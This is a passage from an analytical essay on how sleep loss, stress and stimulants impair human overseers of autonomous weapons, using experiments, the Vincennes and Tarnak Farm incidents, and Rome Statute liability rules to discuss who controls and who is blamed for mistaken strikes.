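Mortar fire hit the invented operator's post an hour before the alert, so at ten past four the operator probably still has some extra cortisol from the shelling. The alert sets off a new burst of adrenaline, but the cortisol it triggers arrives only after a 15-second decision is over.

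The first wave of the stress response sharpens attention to the threat but also narrows it. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how people caught up in a violent crime tend to fix on the weapon and lose the wider scene. *Battlefield ethics training* also lists weaker short-term memory, more lapses of attention and more reliance on mental shortcuts among the effects of stress. Cortisol tends to strengthen the memory of a frightening event but can make it harder to recall things learned earlier. A stressed operator might watch the supposed launcher closely, miss the people on the road, and forget that the evening's briefing mentioned a furniture workshop in the village.

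### An order to fire in Norway

A Norwegian experiment published in 2001 tested whether military students, all first or second lieutenants, would hold fire when short of sleep and under severe stress. They had orders to fire live ammunition at human-shaped dummies, but the targets suddenly turned out to be people. The researchers had presumably made the weapons or ammunition safe without telling the students.

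Fifty-nine per cent of the students fired. The 41 per cent who held fire all said they had noticed people in the target area, but only one of them tried to warn the others to stop.

FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, has followed cadets through the Military Academy's combat course since the early 1970s and reports that they need about a week afterwards to return to a normal sleep pattern. *Sustained Military Operations and Cognitive Performance* (2016), a review of seven field studies, covers a five-day exercise in which soldiers slept an estimated one to three hours and ate about an eighth of the energy they used.

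The experiment shows that trained officers in this state may fire on people when ordered to fire on dummies. It doesn't show that exhaustion was the reason, because the published summary reports no rested group. Rested people also obey orders they should refuse. In Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. The two tests are too different to compare closely, but many rested lieutenants might also have fired.

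The precision of the result also depends on the size of the group, which the summary does not give. Its percentages fit 10 people out of 17 as well as 26 out of 44. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 78 per cent with the smaller group, and from 44 to 72 per cent with the larger.

It is also unclear why some students fired. Those who held fire had seen the people, but those who fired may have overlooked them, seen them too late to stop, or seen them and assumed that the order still stood. If most of them saw nothing, the experiment mainly tested attention, but if they saw the people and fired anyway, they were unable or unwilling to act on what they knew.

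The silence of those who held fire is as worrying as the shots. Each kept control of one weapon but let the rest of the attack continue. Perhaps there was no time to shout, or they assumed that the others had seen the people too. Soldiers may also be reluctant to challenge one another. *Battlefield ethics training* reviews a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq in which fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. A second overseer adds little protection if they notice a mistake and say nothing.

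### False alarms and misses

Shooting tests can separate false alarms, which are shots at people who should not be targets, from misses, which are failures to shoot people who should be. *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* used the Police Officer's Dilemma, a task in which Black and white men appear on a screen holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. The player has 630 milliseconds to press one key to shoot or another to hold fire.

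The number of unarmed people shot doesn't reveal why a tired player shoots them. The player may have lowered the decision criterion, meaning the amount of evidence they want before shooting, or may have become worse at telling the two kinds of target apart. Psychologists measure the second ability with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of armed targets shot, F is the share of unarmed targets shot, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the player can't tell the targets apart. The table gives three invented players.

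| Player | Armed men shot, of 50 | Unarmed men shot, of 50 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 45 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Tired and quicker to shoot | 48 | 10 | 2.6 |
| Tired and worse at telling targets apart | 40 | 10 | 1.7 |

Suppose two tired players in a shooting game each shoot twice as many unarmed men as a rested player. The first shoots on too little evidence, and a commander could correct this by requiring stronger evidence before each shot. The second is poor at telling armed men from unarmed ones. Requiring stronger evidence would make this player miss even more armed men, without making the player better at telling the two apart.

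Exhaustion can make soldiers fire when they shouldn't or fail to fire when they should. *Menneskelige faktorer i strid* (Hassfjell, 2001), a Norwegian survey of research on people in combat, lists friendly fire, paralysis and failure to fire among the likely results of exhaustion.

The clearest sign of failing judgment in controlled tests comes from 15 American soldiers, whose results appear in *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review. The soldiers had to shoot foes and spare friends while doing a demanding mental task. After one night with two hours in bed they made more errors, and after a second such night they also detected fewer high-value targets. They became worse at deciding what to aim at, but their accuracy in hitting foes did not change significantly on either day.

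Mental effort can have a similar effect without sleep loss. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* tested 20 American infantrymen on a live-fire range and found that they made worse decisions about when to shoot after tiring mental work. An overseer who has spent six hours checking targets may be similarly tired halfway through a normal shift.

Other results are weaker or point the other way. The results in *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance* did not confirm the researchers' expectation that sleep deprivation would worsen soldiers' performance in scenes where they had to decide whether to shoot. In *Sleep and Infantry Battle Drill Performance in Special Operations Soldiers*, Mantua, Shevchik and colleagues (2022) watched 15 inexperienced soldiers clear rooms with live ammunition. Those who said they had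 slept less than seven hours a night over the past month made 1.71 errors per run, compared with 0.63 for the others.

But most of the errors Mantua and colleagues describe were lapses in drill, such as scanning the wrong part of the room, rather than shots at the wrong person. Sleep measured by wrist sensors during the week before showed no link to errors. Two of the 14 correlations the researchers calculated between sleep and errors were significant, so chance may account for part of the result.

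Soldiers with more time to think seem to cope better. In *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* (2023), 48 American servicemen spent two days on half their normal sleep and half the food they needed. They read a description of a military situation, watched a video that sometimes contradicted it, and had 105 seconds to type a plan. Their score depended partly on noticing any contradiction and responding lawfully and ethically.

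Their average score fell by only 1.7 per cent, while their vigilance fell by 11.3 per cent. Practice may have hidden some of the decline, because the men saw the same 18 situations both times. Still, as in the Norwegian task, the situation no longer matched the order, and these men had almost two minutes to deal with it.

### Under direct fire

Biggs and colleagues studied 24 male American soldiers and marines on a close-combat course. Before the main training, each man cleared a building containing an armed attacker, an aggressive but unarmed person, and a passive unarmed one, all played by actors. The weapons fired painful but non-lethal rounds. All 24 shot the attacker, and seven (29 per cent) also shot at least one of the unarmed people. Six shot the aggressive person and two shot the passive one, including one man who shot both.

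In the main exercise, held after midnight at the end of a full day awake, pairs of men fired at each other at close range. On average, the exercise lasted 28 minutes, about five of them spent shooting, and each man was hit 69 times. Cortisol in their saliva rose from 0.13 to 0.83 micrograms per decilitre. Immediately afterwards, the men thought the exercise had lasted about 15 minutes and that they had each been hit about 26 times. Men whose cortisol rose more tended to underestimate more.

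The seven who had shot an unarmed person also underestimated more than the others. Biggs and colleagues suggest that stress makes people act less on their goals and more on whatever appears in front of them, so they may shoot at anything that moves. That would explain why the men who lost track of events were also the ones who fired wrongly. However, the shooting test and the estimates came from different exercises, and the sample is so small that the size of the link is almost impossible to judge. The estimated odds ratio is 93, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to more than 5,000.

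After training, none of the men shot an unarmed person. If training and practice made no difference, and each of the seven changes was equally likely to be for better or worse, all seven would be improvements less than 1 time in 100. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the men had already met the same kinds of role player. Biggs and colleagues also count all 24 men in the second test, although one missed it because of illness.

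### Breaking off an action

Holding fire often means stopping something already under way. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task* reports a laboratory version of this, in which people respond to a signal as fast as they can but, on some trials, must switch to a different response when they get a second signal. The computer varies the delay between the signals, and a longer delay makes switching harder because the first response is further along.

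Sleep-deprived people needed the second signal sooner. On the trials meant to produce few errors, they made about twice as many errors as when rested, even though the delay before that signal was shorter. They also more often failed to respond at all. An overseer in the same state would need an earlier warning to call off an attack, and might do nothing when the warning came.

Drilling soldiers until they hold fire automatically may not fully protect against the effects of exhaustion. According to *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (UT News, 2009), the psychologists Todd Maddox and David Schnyer found that moderate sleep loss harms automatic, accurate responses too, and makes some people abandon a faster, more accurate way of deciding.

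### Moral choices after stress or hard exercise

Acute stress may make people more reluctant to sacrifice someone. In an experiment published in 2012, volunteers tested just after a stressful laboratory session accepted fewer sacrifices in personal dilemmas than unstressed volunteers did. The Walter Reed volunteers shifted in the opposite direction after 53 hours awake.

Hard exercise seems to act in the same direction as stress, though on different dilemmas. Weippert and colleagues had 32 fit men cycle for 25 minutes, half at a moderate pace and half near their limit, and gave them dilemmas during the last five minutes. Some dilemmas involved pushing a person hard, and others pressing a button. The men near their limit tended to become less willing than they had been during easy cycling to press the button to save five people at the cost of one. The two groups did not differ in this way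 on the pushing dilemmas.

The button is the closer match to an approval screen, so this is some evidence that an exhausted operator might refuse more strikes. The evidence is weak because each group had 16 men, and Weippert and colleagues counted results as trends if chance alone could produce them up to one time in ten.

Evidence from war looks less reassuring. In the survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about 10 per cent admitted mistreating a civilian unnecessarily. Those who reported unethical attitudes or behaviour were twice as likely as others to show signs of a mental health problem such as depression, anxiety or acute stress. The distress may have led to the mistreatment or followed from it. Months of combat also differ from 15 minutes of stress, and abusing a civilian face to face is a different kind of failure from approving a doubtful strike.

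### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One of them had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft still on the ground. Others then reported that the approaching aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The captain had meant to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until it was about 10 away, after repeated radio warnings had brought no answer. He had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes.

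The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. In its account, once key crew members expected an attack, they fitted later information to that expectation. A National Academies report repeats a similar suggestion by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, though as conjecture. The Navy's inquiry recommended further study of stress in the crews of modern warships.

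Nobody measured the crew's stress, and there are other explanations. The displays showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so a crew member had to compare readings while the ship manoeuvred and fired its guns. The crew of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. They were under less pressure, but they were also different people using different equipment.

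The captain was able to hold fire, and did so for 10 miles, but his crew's reports had given him a distorted picture of the aircraft. More self-restraint would have delayed the launch a little longer but probably wouldn't have prevented it, because the aircraft still appeared to be closing in. A commander who depends on other people's summaries has only as much control as those summaries allow, and the same applies to an overseer who depends on software.

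### Whether an approval screen makes holding fire easier

Operators at a screen escape some of the pressures on the men in the close-combat course. The person on the screen isn't shooting at them, so they have less reason to fire in self-defence. They also don't have to stop themselves when they are already raising a rifle.

Requiring approval for each attack may help even more, because an operator who freezes or nods off then holds fire without trying. If the weapon instead attacks unless someone stops it, the same lapse lets the attack go ahead. Suppose that software recommends 200 strikes on launchers, 4 of them wrongly, and a tired overseer fails to respond to one in ten. If the weapon needs approval, those 20 lapses block 20 strikes, of which on average 19.6 would have hit real launchers. If the weapon attacks by default, all 20 go ahead, including on average 0.4 wrong ones. Requiring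 approval protects civilians from the overseer's lapses but lets some launchers escape.

That protection covers only lapses, not an operator who is awake and approves out of habit. *Examining cognition in action* compares soldiers' performance in a simulated shooting drill with the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people respond to frequent signals and hold back on rare ones. An overseer who receives 49 right recommendations for every wrong one is doing much the same thing. In the virtual reality test, support troops tended to shoot faster the second time, and the researchers suggest that participants had learned the figures often carried guns. An overseer using good software would similarly learn that its recommendations are usually right.

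Distance also hides the evidence that might stop someone from firing. The Norwegian students who held fire had seen people. An operator may see a blurred shape labelled "launcher", and would have to work out that the label is wrong before having any reason to refuse.

In an American army simulation from around 1980, artillery teams calculated how to aim distant guns at targets they couldn't see, during a mock battle lasting about a day and a half. Early on, when researchers asked them to fire on a hospital, the teams checked their map, recognised the target and refused. After about a day, the exhausted teams had stopped updating the map, and they fired on such targets without hesitation because they no longer knew what they were aiming at. Their calculations stayed accurate throughout, so an observer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

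Staff away from the front aren't necessarily rested enough to avoid this. In 14-day American exercises described in a National Academies chapter, soldiers in squads and crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while those at battalion and brigade level, where staffs plan and coordinate much of the fighting, slept little more than four.

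## Who is responsible when the overseer was impaired

Lawyers for two American pilots who bombed allied soldiers argued in 2003 that a stimulant issued by the Air Force might have impaired the pilots' judgment. The pilots were flying F-16 fighters, not autonomous weapons, but an operator who approves a mistaken strike while exhausted or medicated could make a similar argument.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

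On the night of 17 April 2002, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the Illinois Air National Guard were returning to Kuwait from a patrol over Afghanistan. Chatham House puts their flight time at more than ten hours. Near Kandahar they saw flashes on the ground from Canadian soldiers practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training camp.

Air Force Magazine's *"Friendly Fire" Pilot Loses Appeal* (2004) describes what happened next. Umbach, the lead pilot, asked the crew of a radar aircraft for permission to pinpoint the source of the fire. Schmidt turned, descended and asked to use his cannon. The operations centre immediately told the radar aircraft's controller to refuse. The controller told Schmidt to stand by and later to hold fire. Schmidt replied that he could see what looked like artillery firing at them and declared self-defence. About five seconds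 later he released a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight. Thirty-eight seconds after his declaration, a radio call warned that there were friendly troops at Kandahar.

Pilots needed the operations centre's permission to attack in that area, but the right of self-defence allowed Schmidt to act without it.

The Air Force charged both men with involuntary manslaughter and assault, and each faced up to 64 years in prison. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *'Go' Pills for F-16 Pilots Get Close Look* (2003), no pilot had previously faced such charges for actions in wartime.

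### The argument about the pills

Both pilots had taken dextroamphetamine. Schmidt's lawyer, Charles Gittins, said his client had to take the pills to complete every mission because the Air Force was overworking its pilots. *US pilots in friendly fire case 'were given amphetamines'* (Buncombe, 2003) reports that Gittins also said nobody had told the pilots about the manufacturer's warning against potentially hazardous activities while on the drug. But Gittins told the San Francisco Chronicle that he did not know whether the drug had affected the pilots' perceptions. The main defence was that nobody had told the pilots about the Canadian exercise.

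The Air Force replied that the pills were voluntary and thoroughly tested, and that fatigue, unlike the pills, had contributed to many accidents. The official inquiry ruled out the drug as a factor.

A board led jointly by an American and a Canadian general blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline and found that failings in their immediate chain of command contributed to the bombing but did not cause it, according to Kozaryn (2002), in *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*. The *Final Report* of a separate Canadian Board of Inquiry attributed the error to perception, finding that Schmidt expected enemy fire and mistook a group of infantrymen for an anti-aircraft gun. It also found that his squadron had filtered out airspace information that might have prevented the bombing, and that neither the pilots nor the radar aircraft's crew knew about the firing range. However, a senior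 officer from the operations centre testified at the pilots' hearing that their required reading had mentioned live firing by coalition troops.

In March 2003 the hearing officer recommended against a court-martial. Three months later Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson reprimanded Umbach for failures of leadership and offered Schmidt a disciplinary hearing instead of a trial. Schmidt demanded a trial to clear his name, then changed his mind a year later. In July 2004 Carlson found him guilty of dereliction of duty, took $5,672 of his pay and barred him from flying Air Force aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* reports that the reprimand accused him of using self-defence as a pretext. According to The Washington Times (2004), Gittins said the Air Force had punished Schmidt to placate an ally. Schmidt's appeal failed in August.

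### Why the drug's part remains unknown

The case never went to trial, so no court weighed the evidence about the pills. Even at the preliminary hearing, the presiding officer cut short one colonel's testimony about them as irrelevant, according to *Defense Puts 'Go Pills' On Trial* (2003) in The Times, a Louisiana newspaper.

Reports also conflict on when the pilots took the pills. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that each pilot took a dose during the flight, while Buncombe reported that they took it before the mission. The timing matters because the stimulating effect of an Air Force pill, which contained 5 or 10 milligrams, wore off after about four hours, according to Elliott (2003), in *Program keeps pilots awake, alert*. A pill taken before take-off could have worn off long before a ten-hour patrol ended.

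*Bombing Error in Afghanistan Puts a Spotlight on Pilots' Pills* (Shanker and Duenwald, 2003) reports that scientists could not judge the drug's effect without knowing how tired the pilots were, how many days in a row they had taken it, and how strongly their bodies responded to it. One expert blamed lack of sleep and thought such a dose would, if anything, improve performance. Another thought the drug might have made the pilots feel more threatened. The Walter Reed trial, in which dextroamphetamine restored risk-taking to its rested level but no higher, slightly supports the first expert's view, but an average for 16 volunteers can't show what happened to one pilot.

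A blood sample could have shown how much of the drug Schmidt had taken, but not whether he would have held fire without it. Without it, he might have been sleepier and slower, and heard the warning before he released the bomb. He might also have made the same mistake, since he would still have expected enemy fire and lacked the same information.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The clearest international rules are in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). They did not apply to Tarnak Farm, because the treaty came into force in July 2002 and the United States is not a member. But they show how an impaired overseer's case would proceed.

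Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur. To convict an operator of attacking civilians, the prosecutor would have to show that the operator meant to attack them. An operator who thought a lorry was a rocket launcher because the software labelled it as one did not mean to attack civilians.

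The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller writes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an honest mistake rules out a war crime even if the mistaken belief was grossly negligent. Under customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states, recklessness is sometimes enough for guilt, meaning that the person was aware of the risk and took it anyway. Even then, an operator too tired to notice any reason for doubt was not aware of the risk. Impairment can therefore remove criminal liability without any special defence, by preventing the operator from knowing what a rested person would have known.

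The exclusion for intoxication in Article 31 matters only if the operator had the required intent, for instance because they approved a strike on people they knew to be civilians. It excuses a person whose intoxication destroys their capacity to appreciate the nature or unlawfulness of their conduct, or to control it. It does not excuse someone who became intoxicated voluntarily and knew, or disregarded the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime as a result.

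The requirement that intoxication destroy a person's capacity to understand or control an act is hard to meet. In the experiments, people given a moderate dose of a stimulant reacted quickly and, at worst, showed imperfect judgment, which falls far short of that threshold. Exhaustion isn't intoxication, so it would have to qualify under a different defence. Lesser impairment may still reduce a sentence, because the ICC's rules list substantially diminished mental capacity as a mitigating circumstance.

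National military law can punish lesser faults than the ICC can. American courts-martial can convict an operator of manslaughter for culpable negligence and of dereliction of duty for ordinary negligence, so an operator the ICC would have to acquit might still go to prison at home.

Military personnel can be blamed for an attack that is not treated as a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for an insurgent-held building about 400 metres away. The investigation found that fatigue and a high pace of operations had contributed, and identified 16 service members whose conduct warranted possible discipline. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some had broken the laws of war, but he did not call the attack a war crime. *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike*, a summary by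 CENTCOM, the US command for the region, describes that label as typically reserved for intentional acts.

### Commanders and states

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the one for operators, but Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If exhaustion led the operator into an honest mistake, there was no crime, so the commander is not liable under Article 28 either, even if the commander ignored signs of the exhaustion or caused it.

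Commanders also have duties that do not depend on a subordinate's guilt. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander who assigns overseers too impaired to verify targets may breach that duty, though a breach isn't automatically a war crime.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not anyone is convicted. The Hague Convention of 1907 makes the state responsible for all acts by members of its forces, and liable to pay compensation if it violates the laws of war. According to Chatham House, a state could breach its obligations if a soldier impaired by the armed forces' own drug programme commits a wrongful act. Injured civilians may find it hard to use these rules, because governments usually bring such claims against each other.

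### Whether an issued drug is "involuntary"

Chatham House summarises the Article 31 exclusion as covering involuntary intoxication. The treaty is somewhat wider, since it could also excuse a person who freely took a drug but had no reason to expect that it would lead them to commit a crime. An operator who took a tablet that a military doctor had prescribed and called safe has a good argument that they did not disregard any such risk.

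An operator with no real choice would fall outside the exception, whatever they knew about the risk. On paper, the American pilots chose freely. The journalist Jon Bonné reported that, besides taking the ground test, they signed a form that described the drug's use as voluntary and required them to acknowledge that the US drug regulator had not approved it for managing fatigue. They carried the pills on the flight and decided alone whether to take one.

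In practice, pilots were under some pressure to carry the pills and to take them. Tom Hyde, an Air Force colonel, told Elliott that taking the pills along was "advisable" but up to the pilot. Shanker and Duenwald found that agreeing to carry them was one of many criteria a commander could use to approve a pilot for a mission. Some commanders insisted that all their pilots carry them, according to Bonné. Buncombe reported that senior officers could ground pilots who chose not to take the drug.

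Some pilots could refuse the pills. General Merrill McPeak, who stopped the programme in 1992 as head of the Air Force, told Shanker and Duenwald that he had always thrown his away as a fighter pilot. But he was describing a time when most pilots he knew did the same. Chatham House notes that soldiers may feel pressure from superiors even if nobody intends it, and may feel guilty about leaving extra work to colleagues. CNAS (2018), a Washington research institute, likewise describes service members as vulnerable to real or perceived coercion.

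Taking a drug that is merely offered is voluntary on any ordinary reading, and taking a recommended one probably is too. It is harder to call the choice voluntary if refusing means losing the mission or a career. A court would have to decide where pressure becomes compulsion, and the ICC doesn't appear to have ruled on a soldier who took a military-issued stimulant. An operator who took more than the prescribed dose, as some pilots did in the 1991 Gulf War, would have a much weaker claim to have been compelled.

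### Three invented strikes

In each of the following cases, software marks a lorry as a rocket launcher, and an operator believes the label and approves the strike. The lorry is carrying furniture, and the strike kills the driver and two villagers.

An operator who had been awake for 30 hours told the supervisor that they had slept, then killed villagers in a strike they thought was on a launcher. Because of that belief, the operator is not guilty under Article 30 of the Rome Statute. Where recklessness is enough, the lie would be the prosecutor's best evidence, since it suggests the operator knew they were exhausted. It would not prove that the operator foresaw killing civilians, because tired people judge their own performance poorly. A military court could more easily punish the false statement and the neglect of duty. The supervisor would share the blame if the duty log showed 30 hours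 on shift, or if the unit was known to penalise people who admitted being tired. The state would remain responsible to the villagers for the strike, even though its own operator deceived it.

If an operator ordered onto a third consecutive shift asks for relief after 16 hours at the screen and the commander refuses, the operator would probably have to obey, because an order to keep working is not an order to commit a crime. The operator could still refuse any strike they doubted, and would bear some blame if they had stopped looking at the video. Most of the blame belongs to the commander, who knew about the exhaustion and could have ended it. Article 28 would still not apply to the commander, because no subordinate committed a crime, so a charge of dereliction would be more likely. The commander would have a good defence if rockets were falling and nobody else could do the job. Whoever left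 the unit without a relief crew would then have to explain why, and the state would find it harder than in the other cases to present the strike as one person's failure.

An operator who had been awake for 20 hours took 10 milligrams of dextroamphetamine on the advice of a flight surgeon, a military doctor who looks after aircrew. They felt alert and quickly approved a strike. The exclusion for intoxication does not apply because the drug did not destroy their capacity to understand or control their actions, and they would not need it anyway because they made an honest mistake. The surgeon is not an accomplice either, since the ICC requires an accomplice to help for the purpose of facilitating the crime. If the surgeon skipped the ground test or ignored the operator's history, a medical or military tribunal could punish that. Chatham House notes that military doctors owe loyalty to both their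 patients and their commanders, so a tribunal might ask whose interests the prescription served.

The surgeon could reply that the operator would have performed worse without the tablet, and, as at Tarnak Farm, nobody could prove otherwise. The commander's responsibility depends on who approved the drug. A US Navy guide for flight surgeons, the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000), allows stimulants only in combat or exceptional circumstances, and only if the squadron's commanding officer authorises them. Under such a rule, the commander would have to justify relying on the drug instead of sending the operator to bed.

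### The overseer as bearer of blame

In all three cases the operator's name is on the approval, which makes the operator the easiest person to punish. Some critics think the main function of a nominal overseer is to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The overseer is blamed for a system they had little control over, which protects the people who designed it and chose to use it.

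Tarnak Farm gives this view partial support. Two inquiries found failings above the pilots, and witnesses told investigators it was unclear who was in charge of the deployed squadron, yet it was the two pilots who were criminally charged. But Schmidt had real control, since he had been explicitly told to hold fire and could have flown away. His punishment was also far lighter than the maximum he had faced. An operator who had 15 seconds to decide and a red label on a screen to go on would be a much better example of someone blamed for the failings of others.

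Heller argues that critics exaggerate how hard it is to hold someone responsible when many people contribute to an attack. The number of people matters only if it prevents anyone from being held responsible. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding the crime. Having more participants may even make it easier to find someone who knew of the risk. Heller adds that accountability gaps also exist when soldiers make honest mistakes with ordinary weapons.

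This is a good answer to the fear that nobody will be responsible, but the critics also fear that the wrong person will be. If a court convicts an operator who had no real chance to catch the error, there is no gap in Heller's sense, but the result is still unjust. The programmer's case also depends on one person having known about the fault. When an operator is exhausted, there is often no such person. One officer cuts the staff, another waives a rest rule, a doctor renews a prescription, and each may be only slightly careless.

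These people can share responsibility, and punishing the commander for the third shift need not reduce the operator's blame for not looking at the video. Criminal courts are badly suited to shared responsibility because they must find a guilty mind in each defendant and cannot add together several people's minor negligence. Discipline, compensation and public inquiries can handle it better, as the Kunduz investigation did when it examined the conduct of 16 people.

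Having the operator's rested colleagues judge the same strike without knowing its outcome could help investigators apportion blame. If most approve it, the fault lies mainly with the people who designed the task. If most reject it, the inquiry should turn to who caused the operator's impairment and who knew about it.

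## Whether control can rest with someone other than the operator

Assigning blame after a strike does not settle who controlled it. The case against relying on impaired overseers assumes that meaningful control requires an overseer who has all five abilities at the moment of decision. That assumption would be wrong if a commander could exercise enough control hours earlier, or if a whole organisation could exercise it together. It would matter much less if machines obeyed the laws of war better than tired people do.

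### Control set before launch

Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it. Someone who sets an office thermostat controls the temperature for the rest of the day, although the thermostat makes every adjustment. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that control requires people only in the policy loop.

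In one of Wood's examples, an anti-tank weapon uses radar, sound and ground vibration to find its targets. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also require several sensors to agree, load a list of markings for objects the weapon must not attack, and set it to shut down after an hour. Each limit prevents some mistakes without relying on an operator to stay awake.

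Wood calls the demand for control over every individual attack a disguised ban. It would outlaw missile defences that must fire faster than a person can react, and arguably ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads.

This account makes control easy to have. The tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons, but Wood rejects that requirement for machines. Someone who forgets that a sick colleague is visiting and lets a thermostat chill the office still controls the thermostat, but uses it carelessly. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls the gun, though the act is criminal. Similarly, a commander who knowingly sends the tank hunter to a building site has control and has done wrong. Wood therefore has a good answer to critics who think nobody controls such weapons. Whether a launch was justified is a separate question, which depends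 largely on what might change afterwards.

Wood accepts that nobody fully controls outcomes, and compares an autonomous weapon to a grenade thrown into a building that may hold civilians. But a grenade explodes within seconds, while an autonomous weapon may search for hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that farm vehicles enter the search area at random, on average once every 50 hours at night and once every 2 hours by day. The chance that at least one enters during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/50) at night and 1 − e^(−*t*/2) by day. For a one-hour search, that is 2 per cent at night and 39 per cent by day. For a 12-hour night search, it is 21 per cent.

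Time limits can therefore keep the risk small if the planner's estimates are right. These may be wrong, because people change their habits in war. Farmers might start working at night because drones hunt vehicles by day. Wood requires users to know their weapon well and excludes weapons that go on learning after launch, but neither condition protects against a change in the farmers' habits.

### Directives written in advance

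In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt proposes a formal way to set such limits. In some health systems, patients can write an advance care directive stating what treatment they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Devitt suggests that commanders write an "advance control directive" for a weapon that will operate out of contact.

The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. They would slow the simulation down for fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speed it up for slow ones, such as a drone crossing an ocean, so that people could follow each decision. The directive would then record the missions and conditions the commander had authorised, how much risk the commander would accept, and who was accountable for what. Devitt lists fatigue among the foreseeable stresses that this planning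 should allow for.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to change the outcomes that matter to patients, because illness takes unexpected turns and few conversations go deep enough to cover them. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to the few functions they are able to plan for, and that it will not deviate from the agreement. But sometimes a plan has to change. Devitt also mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. A weapon out of contact cannot abandon such a plan the way commanders on the spot can.

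Medical directives also get much of their authority from consent, since patients decide about their own bodies. People near a weapon's target have not consented, so a directive for the weapon can get its authority only from the quality of the planning. A patient's directive is valid only if the patient was mentally capable and properly informed when making it. Devitt applies the same conditions to commanders and argues that one who received only part of the relevant information cannot be fully responsible for the result. A directive that a commander wrote after 30 hours awake would be open to a similar challenge.

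### Whether planners are in better condition

Control in advance thus still requires a fit person, but at an earlier time. Heller thinks this is an improvement and wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term from M. L. Cummings. Before an attack, people would certify that the target is lawful and that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. Heller concedes that planners are also subject to bias and fatigue, but argues that they decide in the calmer moments before a battle, when they have time to reason deliberately and don't have to go from boredom to full attention within seconds.

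The evidence on sleep loss supports this only in part. When American servicemen on half their normal sleep had 105 seconds to respond to a situation, their scores barely fell. But the Norwegian naval cadets had 20 minutes to plan, and after five short nights they still listed about a third fewer moral problems than when rested. Extra time seems to help tired people deal with a problem they are given. It may help them less to notice one unprompted, which is what setting limits for a weapon requires. Planners are also not necessarily the best rested. In the 14-day American exercises, brigade staffs slept far less than the squads.

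Heller also treats the people who program a weapon and those who activate it as one group. A programmer may work in an office months before the attack, but the person who activates the weapon could be in a trench at four in the morning, awake for 20 hours like the operator in the invented case.

A planner's mistake can also do more damage than an operator's misreading of one video, which may cause one wrong strike, because a planner who forgets about the night harvest exposes farmers to every weapon launched under that plan. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Heller recounts that the military expected a suicide attack from a car of a particular make and model at that location, and that operators discounted signs that they were watching somebody else. Heller uses the case to show how unreliable people are when they control an attack.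 But the mistaken expectation came before the attack, and a weapon programmed in advance with the same description would probably have struck the same car.

Planning has the advantage that it can usually be delayed. A commander who is too tired to set limits reliably at night can ask a colleague to check them in the morning, but there is no time for such a check when a lorry is 15 seconds from a village.

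### Control by an institution

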